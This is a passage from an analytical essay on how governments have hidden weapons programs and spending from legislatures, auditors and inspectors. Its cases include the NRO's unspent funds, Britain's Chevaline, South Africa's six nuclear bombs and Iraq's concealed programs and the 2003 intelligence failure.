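The NRO's history shows how much money can build up unnoticed. The government did not acknowledge that the office existed until 1992. In 1994 leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee complained that the NRO was building a headquarters beside a busy road in Virginia, near Washington, for more than $300 million, and had not made the full cost clear to them.

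The office's finances then drew closer attention, and in 1995 overseers and reporters learned that it had accumulated more than $1 billion in unspent funds. By 1996 the estimate was close to $4 billion. Congress had voted this money for satellite programs that did not need it yet, partly because satellites already in orbit were lasting longer than planned. Managers had kept the balances. John Deutch, the Director of Central Intelligence, removed the office's director and deputy director in February 1996.

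A reserve of that size could pay for the first years of a secret weapons program without a new request to Congress, though no one has shown that the NRO used its reserves this way. The committees had approved every dollar but did not know how much was left. This was a failure of basic accounting, and the NRO's clean audit opinion in 2023 suggests that auditors can fix such failures.

### The inspectors general

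Inspectors general audit and investigate federal departments from within, and the Pentagon's oversees its annual audit. The Secretary of Defense may legally stop any of that inspector general's audits or investigations to protect national security, but Congress must then be told. In January 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, Robert Storch. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful because Trump had not given Congress the required 30 days' notice and reasons, but she did not reinstate the officials.

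The Pentagon inspector general's office still functions, and released the latest audit results in November 2026. It may audit spare parts and payroll well. But an inspector general who found a force that answered only to the president would be in a much weaker position, because the president could fire him and leave the courts to rule on the dismissal months later.

### Large new programs with few details

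Members of Congress have recently complained that they learn little even about programs the government openly advertises. The clearest case is Golden Dome, a planned missile defense system for the United States. Congress provided money for it even though House and Senate appropriators wrote, in the statement accompanying the fiscal 2026 spending bill, that the Pentagon had given them too little budget information to assess the program's funding or oversee its plans.

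The 2027 request includes $17.5 billion for a Golden Dome fund, of which $17.1 billion would come from one-time legislation outside the annual defense bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $9.4 billion of this that senators moved back into the regular budget. The change matters for oversight because officials who depend on annual funding have to answer questions each year.

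Congress had already struggled to track the $156.2 billion in one-time defense money it approved in 2025. According to a U.S. Senate letter reproduced on an internet forum, the Defense Department missed its deadline for a spending plan and then reportedly classified the plan for about $90 billion. The letter pointed out that the law also paid for barracks improvements and personnel benefits, which have little need for secrecy. The department eventually supplied a plan, but in a form that most people could not read.

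The main fiscal 2026 budget documents did not appear until late June 2025, and they omitted the usual projections for the following four years (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Those projections would have helped members see whether a small program was about to grow large. At a closed hearing in July 2026, several House appropriators reportedly asked for more detail on a further request for $67.1 billion.

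For an automated force, the largest gap in public spending detail concerns the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which appears to have taken over an earlier program to buy drones in large numbers. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How ’27 Budget Requests Compare*, the request to Congress would give this little-known organization $53.6 billion in new funds. The whole Space Force received $31.6 billion in 2026. Full details of how the group would spend the money were not yet available when the magazine reported the request. Classified briefings may contain much more, and there is no sign that the group is doing anything improper.

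### Britain's £1 billion warhead upgrade

In Britain, where ministers have no duty to tell the opposition, the government secretly modified the warheads and decoys on its Polaris submarine missiles in the 1970s so that they could get past the defenses around Moscow. Parliament voted for the money for this project, called Chevaline, each year as part of the defense budget, but ministers did not disclose it until January 1980. Defence Secretary Francis Pym then told the House of Commons that it would cost about £1 billion, several times the early estimates, though high inflation explains part of the rise.

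The work had stayed secret through two changes of governing party. A Conservative government began it, Labour continued it and the Conservatives announced it. Labour ministers had a political reason to keep quiet, because their party had promised in its October 1974 manifesto not to move to a new generation of nuclear weapons. The official reason for the secrecy was the Soviet Union, but the secrecy also protected ministers from their own supporters.

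The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticized the concealment in 1982. By then the upgraded missiles were entering service, and the committee could only ask for better information about future projects.

### Enemies read budgets too

There are serious arguments for secret budgets. If a public budget shows a program moving from a research line to a procurement line, a rival can infer that the design is finished and begin work on a countermeasure. Harrison notes that classified programs can sometimes deliver weapons faster, and that the possibility of unknown weapons complicates an adversary's planning. Secret programs produced the F-117 stealth fighter and the Corona reconnaissance satellites.

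He also found that the Pentagon and Congress usually oversee such programs less closely. This may have led to the failure of a spy satellite project, part of which the government canceled in 2005 after reported losses of $4 billion. Open programs waste money too, so this example proves little by itself, but fewer people were able to notice the trouble early.

The usual reply is that Congress can oversee a program without publishing anything about it. Cleared committees can read the annex, question officials in closed session and cut the funds. Some secrecy has also been unnecessary. Governments long refused to publish even total intelligence spending, but the department now states that releasing the military intelligence total does not jeopardize any classified activity.

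I think the reply is right about ordinary classified programs, because the risk that a rival will read the budget is no reason to withhold it from a cleared committee. To justify waived programs, one must also argue that the committees themselves would leak. The Manhattan Project gives that argument little support, since its secrets reached Moscow through scientists rather than legislators.

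## How did South Africa build six nuclear bombs in secret, and who found out?

On March 24, 1993, President F. W. de Klerk told South Africa's parliament that the country had secretly built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them. This was parliament's first official account of the program. Foreign governments had known about a nuclear test site since 1977 and had been suspicious of the uranium plant's purpose for even longer.

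The program was much smaller than the Manhattan Project. It employed a few hundred people at its height and took a small fraction of the defense budget, so officials had far less to explain. They could not hide the uranium plant, but they had a civilian explanation for it before they had a working bomb design.

### Nuclear explosives for mining

In 1969 the Atomic Energy Board, South Africa's civilian nuclear agency, set up a committee to study whether nuclear explosions could help the mining industry. The idea was respectable at the time, and both the United States and the Soviet Union pursued it. Two years later the minister of mines allowed secret research on a device. David Albright described the work in a 1994 report for the Institute for Science and International Security, an American group that studies the spread of nuclear weapons. A small team from the board worked at Somchem, an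 explosives plant near Cape Town. An Armscor official told Albright he doubted that the plant's managers knew what the team was doing.

In May 1974 the team tested a scale model of a gun-type bomb, the simplest kind, which fires one piece of uranium into another. Prime Minister John Vorster then approved the development of nuclear explosives and an underground test site.

Those involved disagree about when South Africa's work on nuclear explosives became a weapons program. De Klerk dated the decision to 1974. Waldo Stumpf, who later ran the nuclear agency, dated it to 1977, and officials of Armscor, the state arms company, to October 1978. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999) also cites an American intelligence report that gives 1973. A mining explosive needs the same enriched uranium as a bomb and much of the same design work, so the civilian explanation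 may have been partly true for several years. An engineer questioned in 1973 could have answered honestly without revealing that the device would be intended as a weapon by 1978.

Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, and South Africa's bombs needed at least 80 percent. Research on enrichment, the process that raises this share, began in a small warehouse in central Pretoria. As more people learned of the research, the government decided it could no longer hide its existence. In 1970 Vorster announced a pilot plant and described its purpose as commercial. The plant, later called the Y-Plant, stood beside the Pelindaba nuclear research center near Pretoria, and anyone on public roads could see its seven tall stacks.

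South Africa did not put the plant under safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that declared nuclear material stays in peaceful use. It had no legal duty to at the time. Many people outside the country suspected a military purpose from the start, and ISIS thinks refusing safeguards should count as evidence of one. The plant began making highly enriched uranium in 1978, but outsiders did not know when it had started or how much it made.

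### A workshop inside a test track

In 1979 the government gave Armscor the job of building the bombs. The government wanted weapons that an aircraft could carry, and its scientists had embarrassed it two years earlier, when foreign satellites found their test site. *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020) attributes the transfer mainly to that embarrassment. Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer, inspected the program's remains for the IAEA in 1993.

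Armscor's contractor Kentron ran the new factory, known as Circle, which opened in May 1981. It stood in a hollow inside a large, noisy vehicle-testing ground, down a turn-off marked "Workshop". The site was meant to look like a storage depot, so most employees came by bus and a roof hid the parked cars from above. Managers kept elaborate antennas off the building and turned down a request for an outdoor volleyball court.

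According to ISIS, Circle had about 100 employees in the early 1980s, of whom only 20 built the devices. By 1989 it had 300. Barletta and Ellington put the peak at about 400 and the total over the program's life at about 1,000, perhaps because they include people at other sites. The annual budget was about 10 million rand in the early 1980s, or $2.9 million at the 1994 exchange rate, and 20 to 25 million rand by the end. These sums appear to cover Armscor's work but not the enrichment plant, which must have cost much more.

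A workforce this small offers few people to recruit or overhear, but some outsiders still noticed signs of the program. Circle's engineers kept asking specialists at Somchem about the physics of implosion, a more advanced way to set off a bomb. Two of the specialists worked out why and began to speculate publicly, until officials told them the secret and bound them to silence under the Official Secrets Act. Later, Armscor posted military guards along the route when it moved uranium by road at night. A local resident demanded to know what was going on, so Armscor withdrew the guards, and the shipments after that attracted less attention.

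### What the auditor could see

South Africa's Black majority could not vote for parliament, and the government had banned the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement opposing apartheid. Official scrutiny of secret spending therefore fell largely to the Auditor-General. The *TRC Final Report*, produced by the Truth and Reconciliation Commission that investigated abuses under apartheid, describes how little he could do. It shows how much an auditor could have learned about any secret military project, although the commission did not examine the nuclear program and the report does not show which account paid for the bombs.

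Parliament created the Special Defence Account in March 1974, the year Vorster approved the nuclear explosives. With the finance minister's approval, the military could use the account for secret activities and for any purchases the defense minister thought necessary. Until 1979 nobody audited this kind of spending, and the responsible minister only had to sign a certificate that the money had been spent as intended.

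A scandal over secret propaganda money then led parliament to require audits of all secret services. But the law let the finance minister, after consulting the Auditor-General, decide how far an audit of a confidential account would go and "what vouchers shall be made available". The minister could also restrict what the Auditor-General reported. Under these rules, the most sensitive parts of the Special Defence Account were "excluded entirely from external auditing" for three financial years.

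Even when audits took place, selected staff each checked only a small segment so that nobody outside could put the whole together. In 1981 the Auditor-General agreed to hire a retired general, who would certify the account on his behalf without telling him what the projects were. The military later disputed that last condition. Officials realized that the arrangement was probably illegal and looked for another.

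A 1986 agreement let selected auditors see the financial files of the most sensitive projects and, eventually, most of the operational files. The Auditor-General had accepted the arrangement after studying the combined file of one sub-project, which cost 23 million rand in 1983–84. Circle spent about half that much a year at the time, so a bomb factory's spending would not have stood out by its size. By the time Armscor finished most of its bombs, in 1988 and 1989, the account was formally open to audit. If the account did pay for the bombs, the auditors either never recognized the spending or kept it secret.

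From the 1990–91 financial year the Auditor-General gave a qualified opinion on the secret accounts, warning that "the level of audit assurance that can be furnished will often be lower" than in ordinary audits. By then de Klerk had already ordered the bombs dismantled. The next year's report added that the auditor's job was to check whether spending was authorized, not whether the activity was lawful or moral, so even a perfect audit of this kind would pass spending on a bomb that the right minister had approved.

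The record became harder to reconstruct after February 1994, when an intelligence committee decided that completed audit papers should go back to the departments concerned. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission found that several departments disposed of theirs. As a result, the Auditor-General could not give an opinion on secret spending from 1960 to 1994. The commission's *Special Investigation into Secret State Funding* gives a total of 2.75 billion rand for one secret account between 1978 and 1994, but notes that departments ran many sensitive projects without registering them as secret. The current law, the *Public Audit Act, 2004*, still allows an auditor to omit classified details on a minister's advice if the report states that they were omitted.

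### The shafts in the Kalahari

The Atomic Energy Board drilled two test shafts at the Vastrap military range in the Kalahari Desert, the deeper one nearly 400 meters. On July 30, 1977, a Soviet satellite found the site. A second satellite made four more passes on August 6, and Moscow told Washington. American intelligence quickly confirmed that the site existed, and on August 28 the Washington Post quoted an official who was "99 percent certain" that it was for an atomic test. France warned of grave consequences for its relations with South Africa, which was counting on French firms to build its first nuclear power station. The scientists sealed the shafts and left.

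The foreign governments had understood the purpose of the site but overestimated how far the program had come, believing that a full nuclear test was imminent. South African officials later said that they had planned a rehearsal with a dummy core and a real test in 1978. Albright finds this plausible, and the Y-Plant's output supports it, since the plant did not produce enough uranium for one bomb until November 1979. Foreign protest closed the site, but the program continued, and the board built a second, smaller device the following year.

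Moscow may have known earlier. Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer who spied for the Soviet Union until his arrest in 1982, told Albright that Soviet officials had raised the program with the Americans in 1976. He said the options they mentioned included a strike on the Y-Plant, which Washington rejected. Gerhardt heard this from a Russian, so his account is secondhand. *South Africa Nuclear Overview*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, repeats the story with similar caution. If he was right, Moscow already knew about the program without the satellite pictures, but they gave it evidence that other governments could check.

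In 1988 Armscor reopened one of the shafts to make sure it still worked. It put up a shed over the opening, and soldiers held target practice nearby as a cover. Soviet and American satellites were monitoring the site by then, and some South African officials believe the satellites detected the activity.

### The flash of September 1979

On September 22, 1979, an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash of light over the South Atlantic. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces this pattern, and the satellite was designed to detect it. South Africa became the main suspect.

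President Jimmy Carter appointed a panel of outside scientists, which concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not a nuclear explosion, though it could not rule one out. The CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and two government laboratories disagreed. Kelley notes that the Carter administration had strong political reasons to prefer the panel's answer. He also cites later studies, including some of underwater sound, that support a nuclear test. He reports that most experts now attribute the test to Israel. As of 2020, the American government had not changed its official position.

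South Africa probably could not have carried out a test alone. A chemical accident had shut the Y-Plant in August 1979, and the IAEA's later study of the plant's enrichment records supported the claim that South Africa did not yet have enough uranium for a bomb. Some evidence suggests that South Africa helped Israel by providing a port and supplies. Gerhardt said the two countries carried out the test together, but that he had heard this only through unofficial channels.

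The flash shows how little a detection can reveal about who is responsible. The satellite worked as designed, but American agencies could not agree on whether there had been an explosion. South Africa did not yet have a bomb, so people who attributed the flash to one were mistaken.

### A known program and an unknown arsenal

By the 1980s most analysts, in and out of government, assumed that South Africa had a nuclear weapons program, and the South African government partly wanted them to. Under a strategy that Vorster approved in 1978, it would neither confirm nor deny having the bomb. If threatened with invasion, it would tell Western governments privately, hoping they would intervene. If they didn't, it would announce or test a weapon. In August 1988 Foreign Minister Pik Botha said publicly that the country could build a nuclear weapon if it wanted to, but would not say whether it had.

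Foreign intelligence seems to have known less about the finished arsenal. According to ISIS, Circle was "essentially invisible to prying intelligence". That may be too strong, because Western services knew about some other sites and have released little of what they had. But no public evidence shows that anyone abroad knew how many bombs South Africa had.

Even someone who knew the plant's output would have had difficulty making such a count. Over its life the Y-Plant made about 400 kilograms of uranium suitable for bombs, enough for roughly seven devices at about 55 kilograms each. Barletta and Ellington write that Armscor added a bomb about every 18 months from 1982. Kelley calls such averages misleading. Armscor found a serious safety fault in about 1982, and in his account it delivered no usable weapon until 1988. ISIS dates the first fully approved model to August 1987. By either date,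 an analyst who estimated the number of bombs from the uranium would have credited South Africa with a working arsenal for several years when it had little or nothing it could safely use.

The final total was one device suitable only for an underground test, five that an aircraft could deliver, and parts for a seventh.

### De Klerk's disclosure

De Klerk became president in September 1989, as the war in Angola was winding down and apartheid was becoming untenable. In February 1990 he ordered the bombs dismantled and kept the dismantling secret. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. The treaty required it to declare its existing nuclear material but not its past weapons work. According to the Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, the inventory South Africa gave the IAEA did not mention the weapons program.

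The inventory did include a large stock of weapon-grade uranium metal. Inspectors who arrived that November soon suspected where it had come from, but their rules forbade them to tell the public. Western intelligence agencies then directed the IAEA to Building 5000, an abandoned laboratory at Pelindaba where scientists had tested the uranium for the first bomb. Details began to leak to the press.

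*The African National Congress and Apartheid South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (van Wyk and van Wyk, 2020) describes how the ANC spent years in exile collecting and publicizing information about the program. In late 1992, by then legal again, the ANC charged that the government might be hiding weapon-grade uranium. De Klerk complained in his speech that such accusations were starting to look like a campaign. CIA analysts judged in *South Africa* (1993), a brief dated the next day, that press reports and outside scrutiny had probably forced him to give the speech.

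The Independent reported that the speech confirmed long-standing suspicions. Pabian (1995), who had followed the program for the American government for over 20 years, called the speech surprising in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program*. Both reactions make sense, since people had long suspected a program but few can have expected a president to admit to six finished bombs.

De Klerk's admission was incomplete. He said that South Africa had never obtained nuclear weapons materials from another country or supplied any. The Mail & Guardian's *FW de Klerk's three lies* (1994) contradicted him with records of a secret 1989 trial, which showed that South Africa had sold uranium oxide to Israel and bought tritium, a gas that can boost a nuclear explosion. The president's office replied that tritium has commercial uses and that the South African bombs did not contain it. The judge at the trial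 learned of this trade four years before parliament was told about the bombs.

By the time de Klerk spoke, officials had shredded most of the classified documents, and they destroyed the last papers on nuclear policy that day. They had also torn out walls and the concrete floor in Circle's uranium workshop, partly so that they could plausibly deny the program if it never came out. A ZNetwork article argues that some records must have survived, and that South Africans still lack a proper account of what their government built. Green Left's *ANC demands full truth on nuclear weapons* reports that the ANC said the government had recently put 3.7 billion rand into the secret defense budget and asked for proof that none of it was for nuclear work.

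### Counting the uranium

The government now had to prove that it had not kept a bomb. The IAEA could not rely on meeting minutes or people's memories, especially since Iraq had recently deceived its inspectors, but it could check the uranium.

Enrichment concentrates uranium-235 but does not create or destroy it, so the amount that enters a plant must equal the amount in its products, its waste and the residue in its pipes. Suppose the records show 1,000 kilograms of uranium-235 going in, and inspectors can find 350 in the products and 600 in the waste. Someone could have hidden the missing 50 kilograms, which is nearly enough for one South African bomb, or the plant could have measured its waste badly for ten years.

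In September 1992, the IAEA reported an apparent discrepancy in the Y-Plant's material balance. To resolve it, inspectors compared the plant's old operating and accounting records with their own analysis of the material. They needed extensive South African help with closed buildings and archives, according to von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, who worked for the agency. In September 1993, the IAEA found it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant could have produced about as much highly enriched uranium as South Africa had declared.

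Kelley's team checked the weapons separately. South Africa had kept a box of manufacturing records for each device. The team also picked up a metal fragment at an explosives site and unexpectedly found traces of highly enriched uranium on it. The South Africans said a workshop had shaped the metal on the lathes used for the bomb parts, which fitted what the team already knew.

The uranium balance is strong evidence about the bombs, because destroying documents would not remove 55 kilograms of uranium from it. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the program. The IAEA had agreed not to ask about foreign suppliers or the aircraft and missiles meant to carry the weapons. Kelley thinks the agency also missed a promising program to enrich uranium in centrifuges, some of whose experts later helped a Pakistani smuggling network. The agency then lost most of its notes from the visits, and a clerk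 destroyed some of the rest in 2009.

### Four people to assemble a bomb

Parliament had no say over these weapons, but no single person could use one. Armscor stored each bomb as two halves in separate vaults, and neither half could explode alone. ISIS reports that the halves could leave their vaults only after three senior ministers and the head of government had each entered part of a code. NTI also describes four approvals and says the president held one of the codes. Kelley remembers the approvals coming from two senior officials at the nuclear agency and two people the government had authorized.

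The accounts agree on how many people held codes but not on who they were. This matters because ministers whom the president could dismiss would have been a weaker check on him than officials of another agency. No account describes a judge, a legislator or a member of the opposition holding a code. The rule protected well against a thief, a rogue officer or a president acting alone, but not against a government whose leaders agreed with one another.

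The authorization check also took time to develop. In 1979, before Armscor took over, scientists at Pelindaba tested the first device in an ordinary building, far from any vault, by pushing one half toward the other by hand with a meter stick. The bomb had almost no authorization check that year. Ten years later it needed four people, but nobody could have detected the change from outside the building.

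## How did Iraq hide a large nuclear program, and why was it later accused of one it did not have?

In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons program, developing much of the technology at a research center that IAEA inspectors visited. Davis and Kay, who both inspected Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991, estimated in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that the program had 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers, and valued it at $5 billion to $10 billion. Iraq had no legislature or auditor that could challenge Saddam Hussein, so only foreigners were likely to expose the program, and they did not understand it until he had lost the war.

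In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, largely because they believed it was hiding weapons programs again. That belief was wrong, and they held it partly because they remembered what they had missed before.

### An obsolete way to enrich uranium

In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, because it expected Iraq to make plutonium for weapons there. Iraq then turned to enriching uranium. According to Albright's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997), the physicist Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who headed the program, later told inspectors that it could not have gone ahead without the attack.

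Jaffar's scientists tried at least five enrichment methods and relied mainly on electromagnetic separators, which Americans call calutrons. A calutron sends a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply than that of uranium-238, so the two can be collected separately. The Manhattan Project used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. They need a lot of electricity and labor, and analysts did not expect anyone to use them again. Davis and Kay call this a major error by intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts. Some specialists still found it hard to believe that Iraq had used calutrons after inspectors began to uncover the evidence.

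The old method made sense for Iraq. The United States had declassified much of the technology, the main equipment was not on export control lists, and Iraq had large hydroelectric plants that often stood idle. Modern electronics also made the machines more reliable than in the 1940s. Iraq ordered the huge iron cores for its magnets from Europe as rough castings and finished them at home. The order came from Iraq's state electricity company, so the foundry had little reason to suspect that the castings were for a bomb program.

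At least one outsider recognized Iraq's interest in calutrons, which use magnets to enrich uranium. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008) describes how an Iraqi engineer came to CERN, the European physics laboratory in Geneva, in 1979 and asked detailed questions about an unusual magnet. The physicist in charge of the magnet saw nothing odd in this, since the information was public, but his colleague André Gsponer concluded that Iraq wanted calutrons. Gsponer mentioned Iraq in a paper on the technology for a 1980 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but nobody took up the warning.

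Gsponer and his co-authors suspect that Western governments knew about the program and found it useful. Their story shows that a clue existed, but it is poor evidence that any government understood it. Curious engineers often visited CERN, and Gsponer's guess looks much stronger now than it could have in 1980.

The choice of calutrons explains only part of the failure. Iraq was also developing centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and for these it bought special steel and machine tools that governments did control. Some of the tools came with fittings made for centrifuge parts. UN inspectors concluded that some manufacturers may not have known who the final customer was, but that the middlemen certainly did. Davis and Kay add that Washington favored Iraq in its war with Iran, which may have helped Iraqi buyers.

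### What the inspectors were there to count

Unlike South Africa at the time, Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had a legal duty to declare its nuclear material. IAEA inspectors checked the declared material at Tuwaitha, the research center near Baghdad where Iraq ran two small reactors. Iraqi scientists developed the calutrons at the same site. But safeguards applied to declared material rather than whole facilities, so an inspector could account for all the reactor fuel without learning what went on in the other buildings.

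The IAEA had the authority to demand special inspections elsewhere but had never used it. No member of the treaty had asked for a special inspection in Iraq or offered evidence to justify one. The agency's directors also had a policy of not working with intelligence services, which left its inspectors inside Tuwaitha with no leads to follow.

Even for declared material, safeguards could detect diversion but not prevent it. In August 1990, just after invading Kuwait, Iraq ordered a crash program to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel and build a bomb within six months. The IAEA knew about this fuel, so its inspectors could have noticed the loss on their next visit. The work had fallen months behind schedule when allied bombing stopped it in January 1991. Albright thinks Iraq would have needed until at least that summer to finish a device. The outside world did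 not learn of the crash program for another four and a half years.

### Trucks, a water tower and a parking lot

The first real clue to the calutrons came from an unplanned air attack. Military planners had listed a large complex at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, as a possible centrifuge or missile plant. Early in the war, an American plane that had been sent elsewhere fired a few rockets at its biggest building. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hurrying to carry equipment out. The planners realized the site was important and had it destroyed, along with an identical complex in northern Iraq, but they still didn't know what it was for. Tarmiya had no air defenses or rows of fences because the army had closed off the whole surrounding area.

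The cease-fire required Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear inspections, and a new UN Special Commission handled the rest. Unlike ordinary safeguards inspectors, these teams could in principle go anywhere, and governments gave them intelligence.

The first team reached Tarmiya in May 1991 and ruled out centrifuges and missiles. The main building had a power supply large enough for a small city, which suggested calutrons. During the visit, an Iraqi who said he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge calutron project fled the country, and his account helped inspectors understand the site.

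The inspectors then went looking for the missing equipment. On June 23 guards kept them out of a military base where they could see covered crates through the fence, and when they got in three days later it was empty. On June 28 they arrived unannounced at another base, at Fallujah. The guards stopped them again but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Inspectors drove around the base, caught up with the convoy and photographed it while Iraqi security men shot at them. Iraq soon admitted to enriching uranium but denied that it wanted a weapon.

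In September Kay led a team into two buildings in Baghdad where Iraq kept the program's records. One stood across the street from hotels that inspectors had used for months. Iraqi forces held the team in a parking lot for four days, and its members read documents to their headquarters over the telephone. They left with copies of about 70,000 pages, including design calculations for a bomb.

The inspectors had uncovered a very large program that was still some way from producing a bomb. Tarmiya had room for 70 separators, but only eight were running when the war began. Iraq declared that these eight had produced about 600 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 4 percent, which was far too little for a bomb and not enriched enough.

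### Thirty-nine tons of food for bacteria

Iraq took much longer to admit to its biological weapons program. As late as March 1995 it claimed that ten people had done a little defensive research. The Special Commission disproved this largely from purchase records. According to FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, a compilation of UN documents, the Commission reviewed all its evidence in the autumn of 1994 and tried to match what Iraq had imported against what Iraq could have used.

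The most important imports were of growth medium, the nutrients on which laboratories grow bacteria. The United Nations (1995) reported in April of that year that a government purchasing office had imported nearly 39,000 kilograms in 1988, supposedly for hospitals. All of Iraq's hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the office had bought almost two centuries' supply of a product that the makers guaranteed for four or five years.

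Other details did not fit the explanation. Growth medium spoils quickly once opened, so hospitals buy it in packages of a kilogram or less. This shipment came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. It left out the types hospitals used most but included types suitable for growing anthrax and the bacteria that make botulinum toxin. Inspectors could find only 22 of the 39 tons. Iraq said the rest had gone to provincial hospitals, where rioters had destroyed it along with the paperwork. It then produced delivery records, which it later admitted it had "recreated".

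In December 1994 the Special Commission asked several governments what they knew about sales to Iraq. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported that Israel supplied copies of records showing that a British company had sold Iraq 10 tons of growth medium. Inspectors also questioned the purpose of Al Hakam, a factory that Iraq said made animal feed. The plans for the factory included costly air filters of the kind a laboratory needs for infectious material, and Iraq had falsified import papers for some of the factory's equipment.

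On July 1, 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for offensive use, but said it had never put them into weapons.

### Hussein Kamel's defection

Five weeks later General Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and longtime head of his weapons programs, left Baghdad and received asylum in Jordan. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) reports that Iraq then invited the inspectors back and blamed Kamel for hiding information from everyone, including his own government. On August 17 Iraq withdrew the "full, final and complete" biological declaration it had submitted 13 days earlier, and admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. On August 20 officials directed inspectors to a farm that they said had belonged to Kamel, where a locked chicken house contained more than half a million pages of documents.

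Five weeks before Kamel left, Iraq admitted that it had an offensive biological program, but it disclosed the filled weapons and the additional agents and sites only after he left. His departure also led Iraq to disclose the crash nuclear program and a much larger effort to make the nerve agent VX than it had declared. Iraqi officials apparently decided to reveal these things before Kamel could.

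The disclosures also made Iraq's later claims to have disarmed less credible. Iraq had destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 without inspectors present, and some of its reports about the destruction were false. To hide that it was producing its own missile engines, for example, it claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles when it had destroyed 83. South Africa had helped the IAEA reconstruct the history of its uranium production, but Iraq left inspectors with gaps in the record that even an honest official might not have been able to fill.

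From then on, searches that found nothing did little to reassure anyone. In October 1997, the IAEA reported that joint teams had carried out more than 40 inspections at suitable sites since 1996 and found no sign of banned equipment or activity (United Nations, 1997). In *Iraq's Reconstitution of Its Nuclear Weapons Program*, Albright and Hamza (1998) replied to statements like this by distinguishing "no evidence of any activity" from "evidence for no activity". Khidhir Hamza had been a senior official in the Iraqi program before he defected. The distinction is sound, but someone who relies on it without asking how thorough the searches were can keep suspecting a country no matter how many searches find nothing.

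### The evidence in 2002

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. American analysts had come to depend on the inspectors' data and had not built up their own sources, according to *The Iraq Survey Group and the Search for WMD* by Charles Duelfer, who had been deputy head of the Special Commission and later led the postwar search for weapons. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies drafted an estimate, quickly by his account, in which they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program.

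The best-known evidence of a nuclear program was an order for tens of thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, while specialists at the Energy Department thought they were more likely to be casings for ordinary artillery rockets. The specialists were right. Iraq had tried to buy the tubes covertly, which looked suspicious, but UN sanctions gave it a reason to buy all kinds of military goods covertly, so the secrecy was not by itself evidence of a nuclear program. The postwar report *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) describes a network of front companies and more than $11 billion in illicit income. The network also bought dual-use goods, some of which could have supported a future weapons program, so the analysts had good reason to watch it.

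Some of the evidence against Iraq was fabricated. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had biological laboratories on trucks. The CIA could not question him itself until 2004, a year after the invasion, and he later admitted that he had made the story up. Less than two weeks before the war, the IAEA announced that documents about a sale of uranium from Niger were forgeries.

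Analysts also misread satellite pictures. They saw more tanker trucks at suspected chemical weapons sites and took this as a sign that Iraq was moving such weapons. A presidential commission pointed out in 2005 that American satellites had begun photographing these sites more often, which could by itself explain why analysts saw more trucks.

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group, with about 1,600 people, looked for the weapons. It had a prewar list of more than 500 possible sites and found no stockpiles at any of them. It also questioned hundreds of Iraqis, including Saddam, and followed up tips that were often attempts to get reward money. *Regime Strategic Intent* concludes that Iraq's capability was "essentially destroyed in 1991". Saddam hoped to rebuild it once sanctions ended, but he had no written plan. RFE/RL reported that Duelfer told senators he could not rule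 out a few leftover weapons or a transfer abroad, but thought both unlikely.

The group's first leader was David Kay, who had spent four days in the Baghdad parking lot in 1991. In January 2004 he said that the prewar assessments had been "almost all wrong" (The Washington Times, 2004).

### Bad analysis or political pressure?

A Senate committee in 2004 and the presidential commission in 2005 put most of the blame on the intelligence agencies. The commission faulted the CIA in particular for failing to explain to policymakers how uncertain its evidence was. But neither report examined how policymakers had used the intelligence. *Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance?*, a study of American policy toward Iraq, criticizes this omission. The Senate committee did not publish its findings on policymakers' use of the intelligence until 2008.

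Critics of President George W. Bush argue that his administration had decided on war and chose intelligence to support it. They often cite a British government memo from July 2002, which reported that the facts in Washington were being "fixed around the policy". *Wilful Blindness* accepts much of this but traces the problem back to 1991. It argues that the Pentagon needed new adversaries to justify its budget once the Soviet Union was gone, and that Iraq became the leading "rogue state". Presidents of both parties then wanted Saddam removed. In that atmosphere, the study says, nobody in the American government seriously considered that the inspectors might have succeeded. It acknowledges that many relevant documents remain secret.

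Saddam also contributed to the mistake. He wanted inspectors to certify that he had disarmed, which would help end the sanctions, but he also wanted Iran and his enemies at home to think him strong. He believed that chemical weapons and missiles had saved his government in the war with Iran and again in 1991. Duelfer notes that analysts therefore had good reason to ask why he would give up those weapons.

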